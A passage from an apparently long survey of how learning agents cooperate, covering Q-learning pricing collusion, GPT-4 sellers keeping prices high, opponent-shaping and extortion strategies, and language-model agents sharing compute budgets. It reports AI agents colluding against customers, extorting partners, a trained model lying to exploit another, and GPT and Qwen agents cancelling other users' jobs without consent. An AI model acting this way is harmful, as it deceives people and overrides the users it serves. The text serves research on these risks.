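Without a third player, the one-chip version of Gifting gives players no reason to form an alliance. The two remaining players tie with 1/2 each whether they exchange chips or both discard, so cooperating gains them nothing. A player that betrays the other by discarding after receiving a chip still wins everything.

The same is true whenever two remaining players divide a fixed total. Their alliance could continue only if they valued each other's rewards, followed a habit or had a contract that still bound them. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' games, a player allied with an opponent, pretended to forgive a betrayal so that the opponent would keep supporting it, then betrayed the opponent to win.

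None of these experiments removed a common rival and then continued training. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) comes closer by swapping two agents between groups partway through training, so that they must learn to coordinate with new partners. But the reward scheme defines those groups, so the agents never have to choose between keeping an old ally and joining a more rewarding one.

An alliance is more likely to last if its members benefit from it even without rivals. A pair in Prisoner's Buddy keeps earning 2 each even if every other agent leaves. In Oasis, two survivors would have enough food, so they would have little reason to fight but also little need for each other.

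## Pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Sellers in a market have a more lasting reason to cooperate than allies against a common rival, who may break up once the rival is gone. Sellers can gain at their customers' expense for as long as they stay in business. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) trained two simulated sellers, each trying to raise only its own profit. The sellers could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they learned to earn most of what a single owner of both businesses would have earned.

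### The pricing game

In each period, two sellers choose their prices at the same time. Their products are similar but not identical, and customers may also buy nothing. If the prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, seller $i$ sells

$$q_i = \frac{e^{4(2-p_i)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}$$

units. Each unit costs 1 to supply, so the seller's profit is $(p_i-1)q_i$.

If the sellers met only once, each would charge about 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium. This is the competitive price. A single owner of both businesses would charge about 1.93, the monopoly price. When den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, allowed only these two prices, they got a prisoner's dilemma with the following profits:

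| | Other charges 1.93 | Other charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.93** | 0.338, 0.338 | 0.118, 0.368 |
| **Charge 1.47** | 0.368, 0.118 | 0.223, 0.223 |

A seller that undercuts a cooperative rival earns 9% more in that period. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable under the condition given earlier for repeated games if the discount factor $\gamma$ exceeds $(0.368-0.338)/(0.338-0.223)$, or about 0.27. Calvano and colleagues used 0.95, so their sellers gave future profits enough weight for the threat of punishment to deter undercutting.

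In the full game, the sellers chose from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. Each was an independent Q-learner that observed both prices from the previous period, so it could respond to a price cut. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 possible responses, each seller had 3,375 estimates to learn. In the main experiment, a seller chose at random 67% of the time after 100,000 periods, but only 2% after a million. Training stopped once neither seller's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

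### The profit gain

Calvano and colleagues measured success by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller after training, $\pi^N$ is the competitive profit and $\pi^M$ is the monopoly profit. The gain is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Over 1,000 training runs, it averaged 0.849. With the profits in the table above, this means that each seller earned about

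$$0.223 + 0.849 \times (0.338-0.223) \approx 0.320,$$

which is 44% more than under competition and only 5% less than under monopoly.

The sellers rarely settled on exactly the monopoly price. In 28% of runs both charged the same constant price, and in the rest they charged different prices or cycled among several. Calvano and colleagues also changed the market and trained new sellers each time.

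| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two identical sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| One seller's unit cost is 0.25 instead of 1 | 71% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Impatient sellers ($\gamma=0.35$) | 16% |

A high profit gain does not prove collusion. As den Boer and colleagues point out, most of the 15 prices are above the competitive one, so two sellers that pick prices at random earn 0.280 each. That is a profit gain of about 50%. Random choice can't explain the 85%, because the trained sellers had almost stopped exploring, but profit gain measures only how much the sellers earn, not why.

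### Forcing a seller to cut its price

Economists usually call high prices collusion only if sellers sustain them by rewarding each other for keeping prices up and punishing price cuts. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained seller to charge, for a single period, the price that would earn it the most in that period. The seller then returned to its learned strategy, while its rival followed its own learned strategy throughout.

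The rival cut its price in response, and both sellers then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. For example, if both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13%, to 1.54, no matter how deep the forced cut was. In more than 95% of cases, the first seller lost more in this price war than it had gained from its initial cut.

Sellers can produce the same pattern without deterring each other. In a two-price example from den Boer and colleagues, both sellers charge the low price only after seller A has undercut seller B. If someone forces A to cut its price, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one, which looks like punishment and recovery. But A never responds when B undercuts it, so B could charge the low price in every period and earn 9% more.

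Such one-sided pairs were probably uncommon in the original experiment. If they had been common, the seller forced to cut its price would often have been the one whose rival doesn't punish cuts, and the cut would have paid off. A more serious gap is that a forced cut followed by a return to the old strategy is only one way to deviate. A seller might do better by planning several price changes in advance.

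### The exploration objection

High prices may also last because the algorithms explore too little to discover that cutting prices is profitable, just as some Q-learners cooperate in the donation game because they explore too little to discover the gain from defecting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) sets out the usual distinction, in which collusion is genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices and spurious if the algorithms have merely failed to find a profitable price cut.

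In *Artificial Intelligence*, Abada and Lambin (2023) studied algorithms that buy and sell a storable good, such as electricity in batteries. The algorithms saw only past market prices and their own payoffs, but they quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attributed this to imperfect exploration. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) later found that more thorough exploration could make such algorithms compete.

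Two identical sellers that never choose at random are an extreme example. They always make the same move, so each compares only the profit of 0.338 when both charge the high price with the 0.223 when both charge the low one. Neither learns that it could earn 0.368 by undercutting the other. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites a study of a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which deterministic learning rules always came to cooperate and rules that explored at random never did. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists low exploration and frequent identical moves among the conditions for spurious collusion, and adds that the timing of price changes may matter too.

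Two results from Calvano and colleagues suggest that the sellers did not keep prices high simply because they had missed a profitable price cut. The sellers tried each response to each pair of past prices about 20 times by random exploration alone. Longer exploration should also have helped them find such a cut, but the profit gain tended to be higher when exploration lasted longer, up to a point.

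The other reply is that the profit gain was small when threats couldn't work, either because the sellers had no memory or because they heavily discounted future profits. This evidence is less clear because both changes also affect how the sellers learn. A seller without memory has only 15 estimates to learn instead of 3,375, so it explores each one far more thoroughly. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that changing the discount factor affects how quickly a Q-learner replaces old information.

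### A replication in 2026

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and then switched learning off to examine their strategies. The average price was 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Two sellers charging this price would have a profit gain of about 87%, which agrees well with the original result.

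The forced price cut had the same effect. It earned the seller an extra 0.035 at first but cost it 0.208 in the following periods, after discounting. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

However, forcing a seller to raise its price set off much the same price war. In 89% of seller pairs, the sellers returned to the same price or cycle from all 225 possible combinations of past prices, so they would have resumed their usual behaviour after any disturbance. The return to high prices is therefore weak evidence about the purpose of the price war. The price war could still be a threat, because a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price.

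More importantly, at least one seller could profit by deviating in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each rival's fixed strategy, and it raised profit by 17.5% on average. The original paper, in contrast, reported that about half of its pairs were in a Nash equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier check considered only a single price change, after which the seller returned to its own strategy, whereas their calculation also allows the seller to keep deviating. If they are right about the earlier method, the sellers' threats deter a brief price cut but not a well-planned series of cuts.

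Part of the 17.5% may be due to unfinished training, since these sellers trained for a fixed two million periods. Five pairs trained to the original stopping rule could still gain 10.4%, but that is a small sample.

The sellers also failed to cooperate with a program that played grim trigger, which punishes a single price cut forever. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut the program. The researchers showed, by writing one by hand, that the sellers could store a punishment strategy in memory, but training did not produce one.

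Too little exploration can also lower prices. With 200 available prices instead of 15 and no extra training, the sellers explored each combination less, and the average price fell from 64% to 23% of the way to the monopoly price. So the sellers seem to need enough shared experience to settle on a high price, but not so much that they learn how to exploit each other.

### Training time and identical sellers

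Training typically took hundreds of thousands of periods. With learning settings at the midpoint of the range Calvano and colleagues tried, it took 850,000 periods, or more than a year and a half if sellers changed prices every minute. One reason is that threats don't deter a rival that is choosing mostly at random. In the two-price game, den Boer and colleagues calculate that win-stay, lose-shift becomes stable only once the exploration rate falls below 29%.

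They also question whether a firm would want such an algorithm. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after the first 165 periods adds less than 0.1% to the total it is trying to maximise. A firm that changes prices every minute would surely be more patient than that. But in the two-price game, sellers learned collusive equilibria less often as the discount factor approached 1.

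Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation before using them in a market. Calvano and colleagues tested whether this would help by pairing trained sellers with new rivals. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered to nearly its old level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso kept learning switched off and found no recovery. Training in advance can therefore speed up collusion, but the collusion doesn't carry over to a new rival.

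Evidence from real markets suggests that slow learning need not prevent higher prices. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose gradually over a couple of years as algorithmic pricing spread. The stations' algorithms may have been quite different from Q-learning, so the study supports the concern that pricing algorithms can raise prices more than it supports any particular explanation of how they do so.

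The simulated sellers also used the same algorithm, with the same settings and available prices, and started at the same time. The 2026 journal version of *Artificial Collusion* argues that this much synchronisation suggests an explicit cartel agreement, especially since the first alternative pricing rule it tested did better than Q-learning. Calvano and colleagues showed that sellers with different costs can still collude, but they largely left competition between different kinds of algorithm to future work. Firms that buy the same pricing software might end up with similar algorithms without agreeing to, but they would not necessarily start using them at the same time.

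### Language-model sellers

Language models can set prices without any training in the market. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives this as a reason for testing them, since long training and the risk of exploitation make Q-learners less practical. In the main study of this kind, by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, sellers based on GPT-4 quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Small changes to the wording of their instructions considerably changed how high the prices went, and the prospect of price wars also seemed to contribute to the high prices.

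Sellers can also collude by dividing up the market. *Institutional AI* (2026) attempts to replicate a 2024 study in which firms run by language models with long-term memory chose how much of several goods to produce. Without communicating, the firms came to specialise in different goods, which left each with less competition.

These results largely answer the objection about training time. However, like the tournaments between teams of language models, they don't show what agents learn from competing. Many of the experiments also use nearly identical sellers, as *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out. That study tests whether collusion survives when sellers based on DeepSeek-R1 differ from one another.

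### Do colluding sellers form a collective agent?

The Q-learning sellers earn close to the highest joint return they could achieve. They also coordinate well, and this coordination is specific to the pair, since most of it disappears when either seller gets a new partner.

If the two sellers share a single goal, the obvious candidate is joint profit. The experiments that changed the market and trained new sellers come close to the causal test of collective agency, and their results are evidence against this goal. The sellers charged much less when they were impatient, whereas a single owner would charge the monopoly price regardless of patience, because today's prices don't affect tomorrow's demand.

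Changing one seller's costs had a similar result. A single owner would shift sales towards the product that was cheaper to make. The sellers instead divided the extra profit in favour of the less efficient one, which lost them some joint profit. A goal that gave more weight to that seller's profit might explain this division, but not the effect of patience.

If the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, two selfish goals explain the sellers' behaviour better than one shared goal. Each seller has learned that cutting its price would lower its profit, and it would cut the price if the threat disappeared. If the sellers have instead failed to discover profitable price cuts, their high prices are a shared habit that even selfish goals don't explain well, because each seller could earn more by charging less.

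Customers are worse off either way. Under the demand formula, 94% of potential customers buy from one of the sellers at the competitive price, compared with 73% at the monopoly price. Raising the price from the competitive to the monopoly level increases the sellers' joint profit by 0.23 but reduces consumer surplus (what a product is worth to buyers minus what they pay) by 0.39.

The explanation affects what a regulator could do. Competition law usually targets explicit agreements, and these sellers have none. If their coordination depends on the particular pair of algorithms, replacing either one should lower prices, but perhaps only until the new pair learns to keep them high.

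## Agents that shape how their opponents learn

Each pricing algorithm learned as though its rival's strategy were fixed. A learning-aware agent instead accounts for its opponent's learning and tries to influence what the opponent learns. The agent is still selfish, but it may cooperate, because its opponent will learn to cooperate only if cooperating brings it more reward.

### LOLA

This line of research largely began with *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced a method called LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is an independent learner about to take one learning step, and considers how its own policy will affect that step.

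Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters that determine the two policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the agents' expected returns. The first agent changes its parameters by

$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The first term is the independent learner's ordinary step, and $\delta$ sets its size. In the second term, $\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$ measures how a change in the opponent's policy affects the agent's return, $\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$ measures how the agent's policy affects the direction in which the opponent learns, and $\eta$ is the assumed size of the opponent's step.

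The donation game, with a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1, shows how the two terms can conflict. Suppose the agent always defects after its partner defects, and cooperates with probability $r$ after its partner cooperates. The partner cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Their average returns per round are

$$V_1 = 5q - rq, \qquad V_2 = 5rq - q.$$

Raising $r$ directly reduces the agent's payoff at a rate of $q$, so an independent learner lowers $r$ to zero. But raising $r$ also increases the partner's incentive to cooperate, $5r-1$, at a rate of 5, and the agent gains $5-r$ from the partner's cooperation. With $r=0$ and $q=0.5$, the agent's full update to $r$ is $\delta(-0.5+25\eta)$, which is positive if $\eta$ exceeds 0.02. The agent then becomes more responsive, and once $r$ passes 0.2, its partner learns to cooperate.

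This works only because the agent can respond to what its partner did. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the second term of LOLA's update for an agent that cooperates with probability $p$ is proportional to $-(4-p)$. LOLA would therefore make the agent learn to defect even faster, since cooperating gives the opponent more to gain by defecting.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth −1 per round and mutual defection −2. As in Baker's experiment, these payoffs make the win-stay, lose-shift strategy unstable. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and usually learned tit-for-tat. When a LOLA agent met an independent learner, the LOLA agent got −1.28 and the independent learner got −1.54. An agent therefore does better by using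 LOLA, whether its opponent uses LOLA or learns independently.

These agents had exact formulas for their returns and full access to each other's parameters. The Coin Game experiments relaxed both conditions. In this game, an agent gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Independent learners took coins of both colours equally often, so their joint return averaged zero. LOLA agents that knew each other's parameters chose their own colour about 80% of the time, for a joint return of roughly 0.6 per coin. When they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour, the share fell to about 60% and the joint return to 0.2.

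Besides needing to know the opponent's parameters, LOLA assumes that the opponent learns by taking an ordinary gradient step, so its predictions are wrong if the opponent learns in some other way.

Even when both agents use LOLA, each wrongly treats the other as an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this "arrogant" behaviour, since each agent expects to shape its opponent without having to adapt to being shaped. Foerster and colleagues tried an agent that correctly assumed its opponent was using LOLA. It scored −1.17, lower than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents scored in the same comparison, so the more accurate assumption did not help it.

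### Extortion

An agent can teach its opponent to cooperate without sharing the gains equally. Press and Dyson (2012) showed in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* that one player can force a fixed, unequal division of the gains, whatever the other player does.

In their example, which uses payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the extorter chooses its move based on the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only it cooperated, 7/26 after only its opponent cooperated, and 0 after mutual defection. In the long run, its average score $s_X$ and its opponent's score $s_Y$ satisfy

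$$s_X - 1 = 3(s_Y - 1).$$

Mutual defection pays 1, so the extorter always gains three times as much above that level as its opponent does.

| Opponent's policy | How often the extorter cooperates | Extorter's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate at random half the time | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperate | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The opponent scores highest by always cooperating, even though the extorter still defects in over a third of rounds. An opponent that makes small changes to increase its own score will therefore tend to move toward always cooperating. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same mathematical family, but it divides the gains equally.

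A more sophisticated opponent could refuse to cooperate until the extorter offers better terms, though both would score lower in the meantime. Refusing makes sense only if the extorter might change its policy. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. Extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer.

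Two extorters do badly against each other. If each insists on three times the other's gain, neither can gain anything, so both score 1. Either can do better only by becoming more cooperative.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to explain why learning-aware agents cooperate. It compares naive learners, which update their policies after every batch of games, with agents that update more slowly and can watch an opponent learn over many games.

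Their explanation has three steps. First, a learning-aware agent that faces naive learners learns to extort them, even if it always defects at first. Second, when two of these extorters train against each other, each one's policy rewards the other for cooperating more, so both become cooperative. Third, training in a mixed group combines these effects. Naive learners make extortion worthwhile, so agents move away from mutual defection, and other learning-aware agents lead them from extortion towards cooperation.

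Groups of only learning-aware agents remained stuck in mutual defection. No agent changed its policy quickly enough for the others to detect how their behaviour affected it, so they had no evidence that they could influence an opponent.

The same account explains why LOLA works despite its mistaken assumption. A LOLA agent simulates its opponent's learning, starting from the opponent's current policy. If it simulates only a few steps, the simulated opponent still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, and the two agents learn to cooperate. If it simulates many steps, the simulated opponent has already given in to extortion. Both agents then try to extort each other and do badly.

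Meulemans and colleagues also developed a learning method that doesn't need the opponent's parameters or learning rule. They tested it on a two-player version of Cleanup, where agents could freeze each other as well as clean and harvest. Learning-aware agents that had trained in a mixed group attacked each other less and shared the cleaning more fairly than agents trained with earlier methods. When paired with a naive learner, they got it to do more of the cleaning, but the naive learner still earned more than it did against agents trained with the other methods.

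### Cooperation from varied opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether agents need a special learning-aware method. An agent that remembers the whole game can adapt to its opponent during play without changing its parameters. This in-context learning could make the agent as easy to influence as a naive learner.

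The agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with 100 rounds per game. In each round, both agents scored 1 if they cooperated and 0 if they defected, while a lone defector scored 2 and the agent it defected against scored −1. A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and the rest against a fixed opponent. The fixed opponent was defined by five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The learning agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced from its moves.

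The researchers used two algorithms, both with small recurrent neural networks that could remember earlier rounds. One was A2C, a standard method that makes actions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), trains a network to predict the moves and rewards in a game. Before each move, the agent uses this network to simulate the next 15 rounds and then favours actions with higher predicted returns:

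$$\pi(a \mid x) \propto p(a \mid x)\,e^{\beta \hat{Q}(x,a)}.$$

Here $x$ is the history of the game, $p(a \mid x)$ is the network's prediction of the agent's own next move, and $\hat{Q}(x,a)$ is the average return in the simulations after action $a$. A larger $\beta$ gives these returns more influence. PPI agents first learned from 200,000 games between random fixed players. They then spent 30 rounds collecting new games and retraining.

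Across ten random seeds, agents trained with either algorithm learned to cooperate with each other. The researchers then repeated the training with one of two changes. In one version, agents knew from the start of each game whether they faced another learner or a fixed opponent, and they could see a fixed opponent's probabilities. In the other, they never faced fixed opponents. Agents ended up defecting in both versions.

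The likely reason is that neither version gives agents much need to adapt during a game. An agent that already knows its opponent's policy can choose the best response immediately, so the opponent's behaviour can't influence it. In Baker's experiments with hidden loyalties, agents similarly learned to defect when they had nothing to learn from each other's behaviour.

The second comparison is harder to interpret for PPI because it also substituted random moves for PPI's initial games between fixed players. A2C had no such initial training, so its collapse into defection is better evidence that the varied opponents mattered.

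### Testing each step

Weis and colleagues also trained agents in separate stages to test each step from adaptation to cooperation. They first trained an agent only against random fixed opponents. It learned to identify an opponent's policy within a game and switch to a good response.

They then froze this agent's parameters and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen agent by behaving in ways that led it to cooperate more. The PPI extorter earned about 0.9 per round and the A2C extorter about 1.25. The PPI extorter earned more than its victim, but less than the 1 per round it would have earned if both had always cooperated.

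Finally, the researchers trained two extorters against each other. Each made the other more cooperative within a game, and training then reinforced the change. With PPI, this led to lasting cooperation. With A2C, the agents cooperated more at first, but some pairs later collapsed into defection.

So the last step is less reliable than the cooperation that emerged from mixed training. Fixed opponents may help stabilise cooperation by giving agents a continuing reason to adapt. Partway through mixed training, agents also tried to extort each other at the start of a game and cooperated more later, which suggests that the same process occurs when all the steps happen together.

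### Larger games

Several researchers have applied these ideas to games with more complex actions. In a grid game from *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), about 10% of the coins that independent learners collected were cooperative. A learning-aware agent raised its opponent's share of cooperative coins to about 60%, while its own share was only about 40%.

Advantage Alignment, a more recent method, avoids LOLA's costly calculation of how the opponent's parameters will change. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is for an agent than its average choice in the same situation. Let $A^1_t$ and $A^2_t$ be the advantages for the two agents at step $t$. The first agent then learns from

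$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\right)A^2_t$$

instead of $A^1_t$ alone. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done better than expected, in which case it favours actions that help its opponent. If it has done worse, it favours actions that hurt its opponent. For example, suppose that $\beta\gamma=0.5$ and an action costs the agent 1 but benefits its opponent by 3. If the sum is 2, the total is $-1+3=2$, so the agent learns to take the action more often. If the sum is −2, the total is −4, and it learns to avoid the action.

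*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a simulation in which companies can spend money to reduce climate risk and investors choose which companies to fund. With five companies and three investors, agents trained this way achieved more total wealth than ordinary selfish learners. The method also worked with up to ten agents, whereas training on the sum of everyone's rewards failed to find the best outcome with more than two companies and two investors.

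This is weaker evidence about selfish agents than it may seem. All companies shared one set of parameters, as did all investors, and each agent's training used the other agents' advantages. Early in training, agents also tend to underestimate their future rewards, so most actions look better than expected. The formula then favours helping others, much as training on summed rewards would. The researchers also had to make climate spending 70 times as effective as in the original simulation to create a clear social dilemma.

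### Language models

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make language models less cooperative. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play against themselves in three social dilemmas. Each model learned to behave greedily, even where it had started out fairly cooperative.

In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins each round. Each coin is worth 10 to one player and 1 to the other, depending on their private rock-paper-scissors hands. The players exchange messages and then submit claims. If the claims total more than ten, the game divides the coins in proportion to them. If the player who values the coins more always gets them all, each player earns 50 per round on average. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins per round, worth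 27.5 on average.

The researchers trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B with ordinary selfish learning, with summed rewards and with Advantage Alignment. The table shows how these versions performed in different pairings.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Selfish | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
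| Summed rewards | Selfish | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Selfish | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Agents trained on summed rewards cooperated almost perfectly with each other, but selfish agents could easily exploit them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned a lower joint return but were much harder to exploit. When Piche and colleagues froze one of these agents and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner found that cooperating earned it the highest return. Another selfish learner trained against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, and learned to exploit it, sometimes by lying about which hand wins.

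The training was not fully reliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down. As in the climate simulation, training required access to the other agent's advantages.

Weis and colleagues suggest that their simpler approach could work for language models, which already adapt in context and learn from varied data. When Piche and colleagues removed the Advantage Alignment term but let agents train against earlier versions of themselves, every run still ended in greedy play. This is some reason for caution, but earlier versions of one model may be much less varied than random fixed opponents, so the result doesn't rule out the simpler approach.

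Learning-aware language models may also use their influence to exploit others. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) found that these models could steer learning opponents towards coordination in some games and towards exploitable behaviour in others.

### From pairs to groups

Reciprocity is simpler between two players, because each knows who defected and can punish that player. In a larger group, an agent that stops cooperating in response to one defector may hurt everyone else too. Partly for this reason, *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) limits its method to pairs.

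The earlier pool game shows how group size weakens an agent's influence. Suppose a responsive agent contributes with a probability equal to the share of the other four members who contributed in the previous round. One member's contribution then raises this probability by a quarter, which returns 0.15 (a quarter of 0.6) to that member in the next round. At least three of the other four must respond this way to make up for the 0.4 the member loses by contributing, even if the member values the next round as much as the current one.

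In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested learning-aware agents in groups of three to five. One such agent among naive learners often raised the group's joint return, but its advantage over ordinary learning shrank as the group grew. It struggled most in games where a majority had to cooperate before anyone benefited.

The effect of adding more learning-aware agents depended on the game. In the group version of the prisoner's dilemma, the joint return was highest when about a third of the agents were learning-aware. Above that share, the learning-aware agents exploited the remaining naive learners too heavily. In a game where only one player had to clear a snowdrift, adding more learning-aware agents helped because they could coordinate on which naive learner would clear it.

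The experiment by Weis and colleagues shows that mutual pressure can produce cooperation between two selfish learners, but it is weak evidence about larger groups. The ten-agent climate simulation doesn't provide stronger evidence, because its agents shared parameters and information during training. A more informative experiment would train separate agents in groups of different sizes against varied fixed opponents, using a game in which agents could reward or punish particular members.

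### Does mutual pressure create a common goal?

The pairs that learned to cooperate were coordinated and earned a high joint return. But a pair can earn a high joint return without dividing it fairly or sharing a goal. In Press and Dyson's example, the extorter and its fully cooperative victim together earn 5.64 per round, close to the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

The agents in Weis and colleagues' experiment defected when they knew who their opponent was, which fits separate selfish goals better than a shared goal of maximising their joint return. If they had shared that goal, the knowledge should not have mattered, because the payoffs were the same and two learners would still have done best together by cooperating. Like price-fixing upheld by punishment, the agents' cooperation depends on each one's ability to influence the other.

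Agents trained with Advantage Alignment also exploited partners that cooperated unconditionally. In Trust-and-Split, an Advantage Alignment agent and an unconditional cooperator together earned 82 per round, compared with almost 100 for two agents trained on summed rewards. An agent maximizing joint return would have had no reason to claim coins that its partner valued more.

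## Language-model agents that share resources or work in teams

Developers train most language-model agents on text and various tasks, rather than by having them compete. Researchers then place several copies of a finished model in a shared situation. Like the team tournaments and language-model sellers discussed earlier, these studies show how existing models behave in groups, not what they would learn by competing.

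Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that this difference matters because a model that predicts text gains and loses nothing from the interactions it describes, so its training never requires it to cooperate. They point out that researchers already have mixed-motive games for language-model agents, but use them to test agents rather than to train them. The training experiments by Piche and colleagues are among the exceptions.

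### Existing models and a common resource

GovSim (Piatti and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether language-model agents can share a renewable resource without exhausting it. Results from newer models on related tasks are mixed. Downes and colleagues cite two studies of reasoning models. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), the models became free-riders in public goods games. In Zhu and colleagues (2026), they followed incentives better than chat models did when reputation mattered. Downes and colleagues explain these results by proposing that better reasoning moves a model towards whatever the stated incentives reward, which may be cooperation or defection.

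They also adapted the GovSim setting for a pilot with 540 agents. Groups of four drew materials from a common stock for eight periods. In one version, each agent started with a reserve of 50, added what it drew, lost 20 per period and left the game if its reserve ran out. To last all eight periods, it had to draw an average of at least $(8 \times 20 - 50)/8 = 13.75$ per period. Agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 13.4, and 13 of the 60 ran out.

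The agents' restraint helped nobody, because the game granted every request in full and no agent's withdrawals could affect another's survival. The paper acknowledges that, because of this flaw, the pilot did not test cooperation. The agents seem to have acted out the cooperative story in their prompt instead of responding to the actual rules.

### One agent for everyone or one agent each

People who share a resource can use a single agent or each have their own. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 77 scenarios across four simulated environments. In the team version, each agent started with only its own user's request, and nobody gave the agents a common goal.

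In the computing environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of tokens (the units of text a model processes). Their jobs vary widely in importance, and the budget can't cover them all. In one scenario, the jobs need 288 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. In the software environment, four programmers want their fixes in a release, but there isn't time for every fix. In the clinic, patients need urgent appointments when the calendar is full, so each urgent booking displaces a routine patient whom the agents must then rebook.

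The table compares a single agent serving everyone with a team whose members can exchange messages. For computing and software, the figures are the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible plan's value. For the clinic, they are the share of urgent patients booked on time whose displaced patient also got a new appointment.

| Environment | Opus 5, single agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, single agent | Sonnet 5, team |
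|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants placed a shared food order or made a group booking. The single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

The computing teams did badly mainly because their members did too little, not because they fought. Claude Opus 5 agents never cancelled another user's jobs without consent. But many agents in large teams never acted, and teams wasted tokens on work they didn't finish. If two agents each start a job that needs 60% of the budget, they can use it all up without finishing either job.

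The GPT and Qwen agents were more aggressive, and cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. This is only a correlation, but it resembles Harvest, where the apples grew back once agents began excluding each other.

### Conflicting interests or missing information

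The single agent also sees every request and makes every decision, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of competition. The software environment begins to separate these advantages. On their own, teams rarely prioritized the most valuable fixes. When the researchers told every agent the release manager's priority order, Opus 5 teams reached about 97% of the best possible value, more than the single agent did. Sonnet 5 teams did about as well once the researchers also told them to drop the last fix.

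Separate agents could therefore coordinate once they knew whose work took priority. But the priority order both gave the agents information and settled the conflict between their users, so this result doesn't show whether the lack of information or the conflict had held them back. A cleaner comparison would tell all the agents to maximise the total value but leave them to find out what the others' jobs were worth.

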